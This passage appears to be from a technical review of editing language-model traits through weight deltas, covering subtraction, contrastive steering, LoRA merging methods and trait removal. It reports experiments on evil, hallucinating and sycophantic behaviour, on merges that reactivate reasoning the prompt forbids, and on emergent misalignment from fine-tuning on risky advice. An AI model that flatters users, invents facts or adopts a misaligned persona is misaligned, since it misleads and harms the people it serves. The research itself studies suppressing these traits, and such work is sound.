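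Training the opposite of a trait and adding it is a safer way to get that opposite than subtracting the original trait. Adding the low-agreeableness delta lowered agreeableness to 1.33, while subtracting the high-agreeableness delta lowered it only to 2.60. Subtraction gave lower scores than the trained opposite for extraversion and neuroticism, but the disclaimers make those scores hard to interpret.

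### Cancelling what two deltas share

If a shared part causes the trouble, one can try to cancel it before subtracting anything. Fierro and Roger proposed this in 2025 under the name contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of the model on answers that show the trait and another on answers that show its opposite, then take the difference between the two:

θ_+ − θ_− = (θ_0 + τ_+) − (θ_0 + τ_−) = τ_+ − τ_−

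Subtracting θ_− from θ_+ cancels the base weights and any change that both training runs made, such as a shift in answer length or conversational format. In the notation used for Sun and colleagues' deltas, (s + d) − (s − d) = 2d. The edited model is θ_0 + k(θ_+ − θ_−), where a positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it.

The cancellation depends on the two sets of answers differing only in the trait. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, the weight difference reflects length too. Random variation between the two training runs doesn't cancel either.

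In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues compared plain and contrastive deltas for three traits they call evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each trait, they had the model answer 20 questions under five system prompts that asked for the trait and five that discouraged it, with ten answers per prompt. A judge model then removed answers that were incoherent or did not fit their label. They got the plain delta by fine-tuning on the trait-showing answers alone, and the contrastive delta by fine-tuning on each set separately.

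The comparison also included activation steering, which adds a trait's direction to the activations at one layer while the model runs, or subtracts it to suppress the trait.

The table gives the trait score (0 to 100) after each edit, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column covers a third kind of delta, which requires no fine-tuning.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Plain delta | Contrastive delta | Training-free delta |
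|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 77.1 | 58.7 / 74.9 | 8.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 77.2 | 0.5 / 76.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 77.1 | 79.1 / 77.3 | 26.0 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 78.5 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 77.1 | 53.7 / 76.3 | 32.3 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 77.6 | 14.6 / 77.0 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 78.5 | 12.8 / 78.3 | 24.5 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 15.7 | 0.2 / 77.6 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 78.5 | 38.6 / 74.3 | 33.7 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 74.6 | 0.1 / 72.6 |
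| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 78.5 | 10.9 / 75.6 | 10.5 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 80.4 | 3.1 / 78.7 |

The Llama model's starting scores, such as 95% for evil, are high because the unedited model was tested under system prompts that ask for the trait. Without such prompts, the same model scores 0.0 for evil, 17.0 for hallucination and 3.6 for sycophancy. The table therefore measures how well an edit prevents a system prompt from bringing out the trait. This is useful because people do write such prompts, but it is different from removing a tendency that the model shows without them.

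By this measure, contrastive deltas suppressed the trait more than either plain deltas or activation steering in all six cases. They also strengthened the traits more than activation steering did. With Llama, for example, the contrastive delta raised the evil score on ordinary questions from 0 to 90.7, while steering raised it to 14.1.

Suppressing a trait this way sometimes severely damaged other abilities. After subtraction of the contrastive hallucination delta, Llama solved 0.3% of the mathematics problems instead of 77.1%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 64.2. The model evidently still had most of its knowledge but could rarely produce worked answers that were marked correct. The answers discouraging hallucination may often have been noncommittal. If so, the contrastive delta would include a willingness to answer as well as a tendency to invent, and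 subtracting it would make the model decline too often. The scores alone can't confirm this, and Qwen kept most of its mathematical ability after the corresponding edit. However, Qwen lost most of that ability when Perin and colleagues subtracted the contrastive delta for evil.

The edits may also have been too strong. Perin and colleagues chose each contrastive coefficient k (4 to 6 for Llama, 10 to 18 for Qwen) to give the strongest trait when added while keeping the answers coherent, then flipped its sign. A strength that is tolerable when adding a trait may be far too large when subtracting it, and a weaker subtraction might have suppressed hallucination without destroying mathematical ability. They chose the strength of activation steering the same way, so steering might also have done better at a strength tuned for suppression.

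The plain and contrastive deltas differ in how they were trained as well as in the cancellation of the shared part. The plain delta came from five passes over its data, while the contrastive runs stopped after at most 100 updates, at a fifth of the learning rate. The difference between the contrastive runs was small and needed large multipliers. The experiment therefore supports contrastive weight steering as a complete recipe, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the cancellation.

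Scores also vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Subtracting the plain delta left Llama with a mean sycophancy score of 32.3 and a standard deviation of 26.7 across prompts. Perin and colleagues observe that intermediate averages tend to mix prompts that reliably bring out the trait with prompts that barely do. A user who can choose the system prompt needs only one of the reliable prompts to bring out the trait.

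### A delta made without fine-tuning

Contrastive weight steering requires two training runs for every trait. Perin and colleagues' own method converts an activation direction into a permanent weight change without any training runs.

They begin with the trait's activation direction, scaled to length one. Call it s̄. For each weight matrix W that they want to edit, they also compute μ, the average input that the matrix receives. A singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple pieces σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, in which v_i is a direction in the input, u_i a direction in the output, and σ_i the strength of the connection between them. The delta is

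ΔW = s̄qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ·v_i) σ_i v_i

For an input x, this delta adds (q·x)s̄ to the output. The addition always lies along the trait direction, and the input determines only its amount. The sign in the formula ensures that the average input gets a push towards the trait:

q·μ = Σ σ_i |μ·v_i| ≥ 0

Subtracting the delta pushes the average input away from the trait. The delta has the same sum of squared entries as W, so the coefficient gives the size of the edit relative to W. Perin and colleagues used coefficients between 0.03 and 0.05 and edited one matrix in each of 6 to 17 layers.

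This simple edit can compete with fine-tuning, probably because trait adapters themselves work mainly by shifting activations in the same way for every input. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, adapters across 18 models kept 88% of their effect with this shared shift alone, but only 33% when it was removed. A computed direction can imitate such a shift, and changing the direction's sign reverses it.

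The training-free delta suppressed the trait more than activation steering in all six cases, and in five of them the mathematics score either rose or fell by less than one point. In a separate comparison, Perin and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer over a range of strengths. Changing the weights still produced more of the trait for the same loss of knowledge, so the choice of layer or coefficient does not fully explain the advantage.

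The edits had much smaller effects on standard tests of the same traits. One set of questions measures whether a model agrees with the opinions of users who describe themselves. Subtracting the sycophancy delta lowered Llama's score on these questions from 95.3 to 92.1 for language technology, from 91.2 to 88.2 for philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 for politics. Subtracting the hallucination delta raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 39.2%. All of these changes are in the right direction, but the drops in sycophancy are much smaller than the fall from 92.1 to 14.6 under sycophantic system prompts would suggest.

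The edits also affected traits they did not target. Subtracting Llama's hallucination delta lowered its evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and its sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. In Qwen, the same operation reduced evil from 69.9 to almost zero and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. These scores depend on a system prompt that asks the model to adopt a trait, so an edit that made the model less responsive to such requests would lower them all. This would resemble the disclaimers that Sun and colleagues saw. Reduced responsiveness can't fully explain the Llama results, because subtracting the evil delta left hallucination at 93.8, close to its original level. The traits may also overlap in the weights.

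Adding a harmless role to the tests, such as a pirate assigned in the system prompt, could separate these possibilities. If the edited model also refused to play the pirate, the edit would have removed some of its ability to play roles.

### Selectivity at higher strengths

Image models give clearer evidence of how much one can subtract before other abilities suffer, because researchers can measure accuracy on many separate tasks. Ilharco and colleagues tested CLIP models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They subtracted deltas for eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, one at a time. In the largest model, average accuracy on the targeted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random delta of the same size caused the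 same loss on ImageNet but left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the loss on ImageNet was no greater than one would expect from any change of that size.

An edit can seem highly selective when tested on one control dataset but not on another. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) subtracted plain weight deltas at λ = 1 from several image models, which reduced accuracy on the targeted task from 58.3% to 28.2%. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on ImageNet, but by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories.

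Park and Cho also varied λ over a wide range, using a different kind of edit. They measured how fine-tuning one model changed the match between pictures and descriptions, then fitted a matrix that makes the same change in another model's final layer. Subtracting this matrix at λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the targeted task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At λ = 1 the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 therefore removed only about 3.5 points on the targeted task for each additional point lost on CIFAR-100, compared with 23 points when λ went from 0 to 0.5.

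Past λ = 1, accuracy on the targeted task and on both controls fell at about the same rate, so the edit was no longer selective. Near complete erasure, removing the last eight points of accuracy on the targeted task also lowered control accuracy by 25 points. This pattern fits the argument from calculus, in which damage grows faster than the intended effect. Accuracy on the targeted task also approaches that of random guessing, so it has less room to fall. The value of 1 isn't special, though, because the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the delta that training produced. Doubling a delta's length and halving λ gives the same edit.

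*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tests subtraction in robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Some skills could be suppressed selectively over a broad range of coefficients. For two of the ten skills in one set, however, subtraction reduced success on every skill to zero, not just the targeted one. Other skills were not suppressed until the coefficient reached about 1.25, and by 1.5 performance on all skills had collapsed. Someone who tested only the targeted skill would have recorded all of these cases as successful removals.

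Training the deltas differently can improve the trade-off. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes deltas for different tasks closer to perpendicular. Subtracting a delta trained this way lowered one image model's accuracy on the targeted tasks by a further 10.2 points without reducing its accuracy on ImageNet.

For personality and other dispositions in language models, the safe range is much less certain. Sun and colleagues subtracted at one strength, and Perin and colleagues reversed strengths they had chosen for addition. Neither result shows the point at which weakening a trait starts to do more harm than good. An operator has to find that point for each model and trait by increasing λ gradually and measuring several unrelated abilities along the way, including some that require long written answers. The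 operator also has to repeat the search after every edit, because the damage from repeated subtractions accumulates. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* warns of such a buildup when developers remove one body of knowledge after another from the same model.

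## Combining several traits in one model

People who edit a model's character usually want more than one trait, such as warmth and brevity. If every combination needs its own adapter, the number of training runs grows quickly. Five traits, each with a high and a low version, give 32 combinations. Training one delta for each version takes only ten runs, and merging then combines the chosen deltas.

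A merge succeeds if each trait appears at its intended strength and nothing else changes. A merged model may show every trait but follow instructions badly, or keep all its abilities while one strong trait hides the other traits.

### Adding LoRA adapters

When software adds the factors of two LoRA adapters instead of their products, the result contains two extra terms:

(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1

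The last two products are the cross terms. In an adapter, A determines which features of the input matter and B determines how the output changes in response. A cross term connects one adapter's features to the other's response. If one adapter makes a model warmer when a user sounds upset, and another makes it briefer when a user sounds hurried, the cross terms would also make it warmer with hurried users and briefer with upset ones. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compares both ways of merging and finds that adding the factors separately typically lowers performance by over 10% on average.

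Averaging the factors also weakens the traits. *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026) gives the formula for adapters that several parties train separately and a server combines. If adapter k has weight p_k, the product of its own two factors ends up with weight p_k² instead of p_k. With four adapters at a weight of 1/4 each, each trait has a sixteenth of its original strength instead of a quarter, and twelve cross terms have the same weight as the four traits.

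Stacking the factors avoids both problems, as *FLoRA* (2024) shows. One places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other:

B = [B_1, B_2], A = [A_1; A_2], BA = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2

Stacking adapters adds their ranks, so the combined adapter is larger, but it reproduces the sum of their updates exactly. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) stacks four rank-32 adapters into one of rank 128. It also raises the scaling constant α from 64 to 256, which keeps the ratio of α to rank at 2. Leaving α at 64 would have cut every trait to a quarter of its strength.

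If all the adapters share the same frozen A, adding their B matrices combines the adapters exactly, without stacking, because B_1A + B_2A = (B_1 + B_2)A. The shared A has to be chosen before training.

### What overlapping deltas add up to

Even an exact sum of deltas can give traits different strengths from those intended. If two deltas have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the component of their sum along either delta is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so each trait can overshoot by 30% although both coefficients are 1. With five unit-length deltas that all have this similarity to one another, the component is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

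Whether the traits themselves overshoot depends on what the deltas have in common. In the personality vectors of Sun and colleagues, the common part is probably a habit of talking like a person. Write each delta as s + d_i, where s is the shared part and d_i belongs to trait i alone. The merged delta is then

Σ λ_i(s + d_i) = (Σ λ_i)s + Σ λ_i d_i

The shared part, s, grows with the sum of all the coefficients, while each trait grows only with its own. Adding five deltas at full strength therefore adds each trait once but s five times. If every pair of deltas has a cosine of 0.3, s makes up 30% of each delta's squared length but 68% of the merged delta's. Lowering every coefficient to 0.2 returns s to its normal strength but reduces each trait to a fifth of its normal strength.

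### TIES and DARE

Two widely used methods, TIES and DARE, try to reduce interference by changing individual entries of the deltas before adding them. Suppose that an extraversion delta e and an agreeableness delta a have only five entries:

e = (0.9, −0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.05)
a = (0.7, 0.8, −0.8, 0.1, −0.05)

The plain average of the two deltas is (0.8, 0.35, −0.15, 0.35, 0). Two large changes nearly cancel in the third entry. In the second and fourth entries, a change that matters to one trait is roughly halved because the other delta is close to zero there.

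TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, has three steps:

1. Trim each delta by keeping its largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Keeping three of the five gives e = (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0) and a = (0.7, 0.8, −0.8, 0, 0).
2. Elect a sign for each position by adding the trimmed entries. The totals are 1.6, 0.8, −0.3, 0.6 and 0, so the signs are +, +, −, + and none.
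3. Average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. The result is (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, 0.6, 0), which one then scales and adds to the base model.

Changes that matter to only one trait now keep their full size. Where the deltas agree, TIES averages them instead of adding them, which limits the repeated counting of s. The drawback appears in the middle entry, where the extraversion delta is +0.5 but the merged delta is −0.8. At that weight, the merged model is further from the extraverted model than the base model was.

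Yadav and colleagues usually keep the largest 20% of each delta's entries. Across eleven tasks, deltas trimmed this way worked about as well as complete ones. Sign conflicts occurred even between two models and became more common as the number of merged models rose to eleven. On the language model T5-Large, TIES averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.3% for plain addition and 88.8% for separate fine-tuned models, so it made up less than a quarter of the difference between plain addition and separate models.

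*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, random draws might drop the second and fourth entries of e and leave (1.8, 0, 1.0, 0, 0.1). An entry of 0.9 is equally likely to become 0 or 1.8, so its expected value is still 0.9. Each output of a layer is a sum over many entries, so the errors tend to cancel.

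Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a delta's entries with little effect on performance, and 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Without rescaling, dropping just 30 or 40% made results noticeably worse. DARE also works only when deltas are small. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changed weights by less than 0.002, but further pretraining could change them by about 0.03, and DARE failed when it did.

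With p = 0.5, DARE keeps both deltas' entries at a given position only a quarter of the time, so direct collisions are rarer. However, the expected sum of the thinned deltas equals the plain sum, so on average DARE counts the shared part as many times as plain addition does. It also doubles each delta's expected squared length. From the arithmetic alone, there is no strong reason to expect DARE to separate overlapping traits.

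### Five personality traits at once

Sun and colleagues tried all these methods on their personality vectors. For each method, they built 128 models, one for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits at each of four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. They did not use higher strengths because the models followed instructions less well once the five coefficients summed to more than 2.

A single vector with a coefficient of 2 had caused no such drop. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain the difference, because five deltas at 0.5, with cosines of 0.3, make a combined edit only about 1.7 times as long as one delta. But the combined edit contains more of the shared part, s, at 2.5 times its normal strength. The limit is therefore consistent with too much of s causing the damage, although interactions between the traits could also contribute.

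The table gives the correlation between the intended strength of each trait and its questionnaire score.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.575 |
| Plain addition with DARE | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.646 |
| TIES | 0.515 | 0.703 | 0.678 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.577 |
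| TIES with DARE | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.623 |
| Prompting | 0.536 | 0.877 | 0.962 | 0.910 | 0.883 | 0.834 |

The correlation between a trait's intended strength and its score was above 0.9 when traits were added one at a time. With five traits combined, the average correlation fell to about 0.58, so intended strength explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Merging with DARE raised the average to about 0.65, mainly because the correlations for agreeableness and neuroticism improved. TIES alone made almost no difference. Describing the desired personality in the prompt worked better than any merge.

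Part of the fall in correlation from 0.9 probably comes from the narrower range of coefficients. Sun and colleagues tested single traits at coefficients up to 2.0 but merged traits only up to 0.4, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the intended differences are small. Testing single traits between 0.1 and 0.4 would show how much of the loss is due to merging. A correlation also can't reveal overshooting, because it would be the same if every merged model came out one point too extraverted.

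Sun and colleagues also asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and measured trait-related language in the replies. The mean correlation was 0.18 for plain addition, 0.30 with DARE and 0.29 for prompting. Prompting loses its advantage in free text, but none of the methods controls free text well.

Combining one trait with a fictional or historical character worked better. Merging a delta for playing Beethoven, scaled by 0.6, with the high-extraversion delta, scaled by 1.4, raised the extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether it was sometimes shy, the original Beethoven model said it was, while the merged model answered, "I am not shy. I am a master of my craft."

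### Personality types from trait modules

In *Domain Expansion*, Patel, Panda and colleagues (2025) tried to give models whole personality types. The Myers-Briggs scheme sorts people into 16 types along four dimensions, such as introversion versus extraversion. For each of the eight poles, Patel and colleagues had ChatGPT write 154 questions with answers and trained an adapter on them. The base model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which chose one of seven answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They merged the adapters four at a time and gave each merged model a 60-question online personality test.

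The test assigned the intended type to 13 of the 16 merged LoRA models and 13 of the 16 merged (IA)³ models. Random answers would match about one. But a model only had to score above 50% on each dimension to match, and many barely did. The LoRA model for ENFJ, for example, scored 54%, 51%, 52% and 60%. Merging also weakened the traits. The introversion adapter scored 72% alone, while the eight introverted types built with LoRA averaged 56% for introversion.

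The figure of 13 is also too favourable because Patel and colleagues chose the coefficients by their score on the test itself. There are 84 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among four adapters in steps of 0.1, so they may have tried up to 84 combinations for each type on the same 60 questions. Testing the chosen coefficients on a second questionnaire would have given a fairer result.

They also added the LoRA factors instead of the products, which introduces cross terms and weakens each trait. (IA)³ adapters have no cross terms but matched the same number of types, so cross terms were probably not the main limitation here, or the search over coefficients made up for them.

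### Counting the shared part once

Shen and colleagues use a better rule for choosing the coefficients. They trained four adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two for tone (warm and impersonal) and two for length (concise and thorough). When a user wants a warm and concise answer, they combine all four:

0.75 τ_warm − 0.25 τ_impersonal + 0.75 τ_concise − 0.25 τ_thorough

To see why this might work, suppose the tone deltas are s + v and s − v, and the length deltas are s + c and s − c, where s is the part they all share. The combination above then equals s + v + c, so the model gets both traits at full strength and the shared part once. Adding only the warm and concise deltas gives 2s + v + c, which doubles the shared part. Averaging them gives s + v/2 + c/2, with each trait at half strength.

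Shen and colleagues compared these rules on 100 requests. They used a judge model to assess whether the merged model or the base model prompted with both descriptions better fitted what the user wanted. Counting ties as half a win, the merged model won 39% of comparisons when it used the sum, 50% when it used the average and 70% when it used the combination of four adapters. One would expect this order if too much of s and too little of each trait both do harm. The 70% may be slightly too high, because they had tuned the strength of the tone for thorough answers on half of the same requests.

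They then compared the merged adapters with each of the two adapters alone on 222 new requests. A win rate of 50% means merging made no difference.

| Requested traits | Win rate against the tone adapter | Win rate against the length adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

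Two of the four combinations clearly did better than either of their adapters alone. The warm and thorough model did no better than the thorough adapter alone. Tuning had favoured running the warm adapter at only a quarter of full strength, so the warmth may have been too weak to notice. Combining the impersonal and concise adapters may have added little because short answers often sound impersonal already.

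General abilities declined only slightly. The complete system scored 85.4% on a test of instruction-following, compared with 86.5% for the base model, and 93.0% on school mathematics, compared with 93.2%. Because the system chooses adapters separately for each request, these scores do not measure the effect of the merged adapters alone. They also give little information about other traits, such as how readily the warm and concise model agrees with a user's mistakes.

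### Suppressed behaviour that returns

A merge can also weaken something that one of the adapters was there to do. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied this with two rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-14B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The domain adapter came from further training on specialist text, and the instruction adapter from examples of instructions with answers. Zou merged them with weights that always sum to 1:

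W = W_0 + wΔW_domain + (1 − w)ΔW_instruction

As w increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the model began to write out its reasoning again, even when the prompt strictly forbade it. Zou counted phrases such as "step by step" and the markers that enclose reasoning and reported a 3- to 15-fold increase over the instruction adapter alone.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because it uses the result at w = 1, where the instruction adapter has a weight of zero. It therefore compares the two adapters used separately and involves no merge. Raising w also weakens the instruction adapter, which would let the reasoning return even if the adapters did not interfere. Keeping the instruction adapter at full strength while adding the domain adapter would separate this effect from interference. Zou does find that performance worsens unevenly as w changes, which suggests some interference. Zou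 also acknowledges that the training data may have contained written-out reasoning.

Zou traces the behaviour to the last six to ten layers and shows that a single direction largely controls it. In another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, projecting this direction out of the scores for the next word fragment reduced violations of the strict prompt from over 80% to under 35%. This is good evidence about how models produce visible reasoning, but the experiment did not test the two merged adapters.

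Merge weights that sum to 1 scale down every adapter, including any meant to suppress a behaviour. That behaviour may return, so anyone who merges such an adapter should test for it afterwards.

### Taking one trait out of a merge

If an operator merged the deltas by plain addition and kept a copy of each, they can remove one trait by subtracting its scaled delta, λ_kτ_k, from the merged weights. This leaves the merge of the other traits, apart from rounding error. The remaining coefficients may no longer be the best, since the operator chose them with the removed trait present.

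With DARE, the operator has to subtract the thinned and rescaled delta, and so must keep either that version or the random seed. In the example above, DARE raised the first entry of e from 0.9 to 1.8, so subtracting the original e would leave an error of 0.9 in that entry.

Subtraction can't undo a TIES merge, because the elected signs and the averages depend on all the deltas together. In the example, subtracting the trimmed agreeableness delta from the merged result gives (0.1, 0, 0, 0.6, 0), whereas the trimmed extraversion delta is (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0). To remove agreeableness, the operator has to repeat the merge without it, which requires all the other deltas.

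Removing one model's contribution exactly takes a lot of computation when many models are merged. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, merge up to 2,500 models and avoid this problem by fixing one set of signs before any fine-tuning, so that each model's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Exact removal then takes up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

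*MDM-OC* (Khan, Asif and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the deltas perpendicular before merging, so that subtracting one should not disturb the rest. It reports that removing a delta from a merged image model lowers accuracy by 1.8%, compared with 12.3% when the deltas are simply added. The second figure is puzzling, since subtracting a plain delta gives exactly the merge of the others. Making deltas perpendicular can also leave part of a removed trait's delta in the model. If the extraversion and agreeableness deltas are equally long with a cosine of 0.3, and extraversion comes first, the adjusted agreeableness delta is τ_agreeableness − 0.3τ_extraversion. Removing extraversion later leaves this adjusted delta in place, so 30% of the extraversion delta remains subtracted from the base model.

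LoRA files are small, so keeping the original adapters usually takes little storage. For large collections, *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes a way to replace them with a compact set of common directions and a few coefficients for each adapter. Any of the original adapters can then be rebuilt, but only approximately.

If no copy exists, someone has to estimate the component from the model itself. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) do this in *Unmerge* by treating an ordinary fine-tuned model as if it were a merge of what should go and what should stay. They run examples of both kinds through the model and find the main directions of each layer's inputs. They then construct a delta that responds only to the directions of the unwanted examples, and subtract it. For each such direction, the formula removes a share

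g = 1/(1 + γ + βσ²)

where σ measures how far the wanted examples use the same direction, from 0 to 1, and γ and β are penalties for large or disruptive edits. The method removes most of a direction that only the unwanted examples use, but leaves more of a shared one in place.

This works well on image classes. Tang and colleagues removed groups of five related classes from a model that recognised 100. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to 0.1%. Accuracy on new images of the other classes was 79.3%, close to the 80.5% of a model retrained without the removed classes. Fine-tuning a copy on the unwanted classes and subtracting its delta did worse, with 2.3% accuracy on the removed classes and 72.8% on the others. In a smaller test, they removed facts about fictional authors from Llama-3.2-3B. The edited model's general usefulness score was 0.630, compared with 0.650 for a model that had never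 learned those facts.

The method fails when the unwanted examples have no directions of their own. For instance, randomly chosen images share nothing that distinguishes them from the rest, so the edit does almost nothing. Personality traits probably have some directions of their own and share others. An estimate might capture what is specific to extraversion, but it would tend to leave the conversational habits that extraversion shares with other traits. Subtracting the original delta would remove exactly as much of those habits as the delta had added.

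## Why traits overlap in the weights, and how to train separable ones

Much of the trouble with subtraction and merging comes from overlap between the weight deltas for different traits. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this overlap, because it favours any weight change that makes the training examples more probable and doesn't penalise side effects on prompts missing from the training data. The easiest change to find often affects many of those prompts too.

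### One push for every prompt

Take a single weight matrix with delta ΔW. When the matrix receives an input z, the adapter adds ΔWz to its output. If μ is the average of z over many prompts, this addition splits into two terms:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ adds the same shift for every prompt, while ΔW(z − μ) varies from prompt to prompt and averages zero.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured how much adapters rely on each term. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for 18 language models and estimated μ on prompts not used in training. They then ran each adapter in two altered forms. The first replaced the adapter's output with the constant vector ΔWμ at every matrix and word fragment. The second subtracted that vector, leaving only the varying term. The table shows how much of each adapter's improvement over the base model remained.

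| What the adapter taught | Constant push only | Varying term only |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (a set language, persona or format for every answer) | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations (such as returning the last word of the prompt) | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules (a letter cipher and a lookup table) | 74% | 26% |
| Knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |

The two figures in the same row can add up to more than 100% because the later layers do not respond in proportion to the push, and sometimes either term alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

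These traits were simple, and none was a disposition like sycophancy. The transformations suggest that a sycophancy adapter might not need the varying term more than these traits did, even though a sycophantic reply depends on what the user believes. Returning the last word of a prompt also requires a different answer each time, yet the constant push kept 92% of the gain, presumably because the base model could already follow the rule and the push only had to switch it on.

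Gröger and colleagues also found that a trained adapter moves the activations for different prompts in nearly the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than the test of running the adapters with one term missing. Across traits, transformations and rules, each prompt's shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the adapter's mean shift, but adapters with random weights reached 0.66. A layer's inputs share a large average component, so almost any delta produces a sizeable constant term. The adapters' low rank doesn't explain the results of that test, because with full-matrix deltas the constant push alone kept 69% of the gain on traits and the varying term alone kept 26%.

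If a warmth adapter adds the same vector for a grieving user and for a user who wants a proof checked, any difference in its effect has to come from the base model's own layers. When an operator merges two such adapters, the merged model adds both vectors for every prompt.

To test how interference from one trait affects another, Gröger and colleagues trained a single vector per layer for each trait, then gradually turned it towards another trait's vector. A turn of 13° reduced the gain by a tenth, and a turn of 26° halved it. Most of this damage must come from the component that the turn adds, because after a 26° turn the vector still has 90% of its length in the original direction (cos 26° ≈ 0.90), and shortening a vector by as much as 20% typically reduced the gain by no more than a tenth. The added component is only 44% as long as the original vector (sin 26° ≈ 0.44), and merging two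 adapters at full strength can add considerably more. Some of this interference may be unavoidable, since a persona can conflict with a required format however the weights store them.

### Directions that the base model already has

A constant push can produce a complicated behaviour only if the layers above it can already do most of the computation that behaviour requires. Gröger and colleagues tested this on saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA adapter could make the model use at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but the adapter's constant push alone produced none of them, so the adapter had to supply the ability itself. After 105 billion tokens, the constant push alone produced between 37 and 40.

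Nadaf's experiment of July 2026 suggests that emergent misalignment works in a similar way. To find the relevant directions, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because only the system prompt changed, the difference in activations mostly reflected who was supposed to have written the response. Repeating this for medicine, finance, sport and programming gave four small sets of directions. Their average overlap was 0.51, where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score about 0.0008.

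Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting these directions out of its activations at three layers. The projection was off during testing, so the results reflect what the weights learned while those directions were removed.

After two passes through the data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 0.024% is an average over 83 groups of prompts and comes from one misaligned answer among 700. In a one-pass run, projecting out random directions left the rate at 27.5%, almost the same as the 27.7% without projection.

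The reckless financial advice disappeared too, and Nadaf measured it on the same alignment scale, so the experiment can't show whether the projection blocked a misaligned persona specifically or the ability to play any bad character. The random directions are also a rather weak control, because much less of the model's normal activity lies along them than along the persona directions.

Removing the persona directions after training worked much less well. Projecting them out while a finished misaligned model was running lowered its misalignment rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf also subtracted the part of the weight delta that writes along these directions, but this part made up 0.3% of the delta, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.

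A delta can apparently make a model use a direction without pointing along that direction. For example, a change in an early layer can alter the input to a later, unchanged matrix, which then writes more of the persona direction into the activations. This would also explain why blocking weight updates along the persona directions during training barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with blocking and 26.7% without.

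Removing a delta therefore doesn't remove the capacity the delta used. Detaching a misaligned adapter restores the base model exactly, but the base model also has the persona directions, so another adapter could use them again.

Pre-existing directions also help explain why adapters trained on different topics overlap. Published adapters trained on medical, financial and sports advice shifted activations in nearly the same direction, scoring 0.90 on a similarity index on which random adapters scored 0.11. When Nadaf added four single-topic adapters together, their effects did not sum. Three of the four raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the merged model did.

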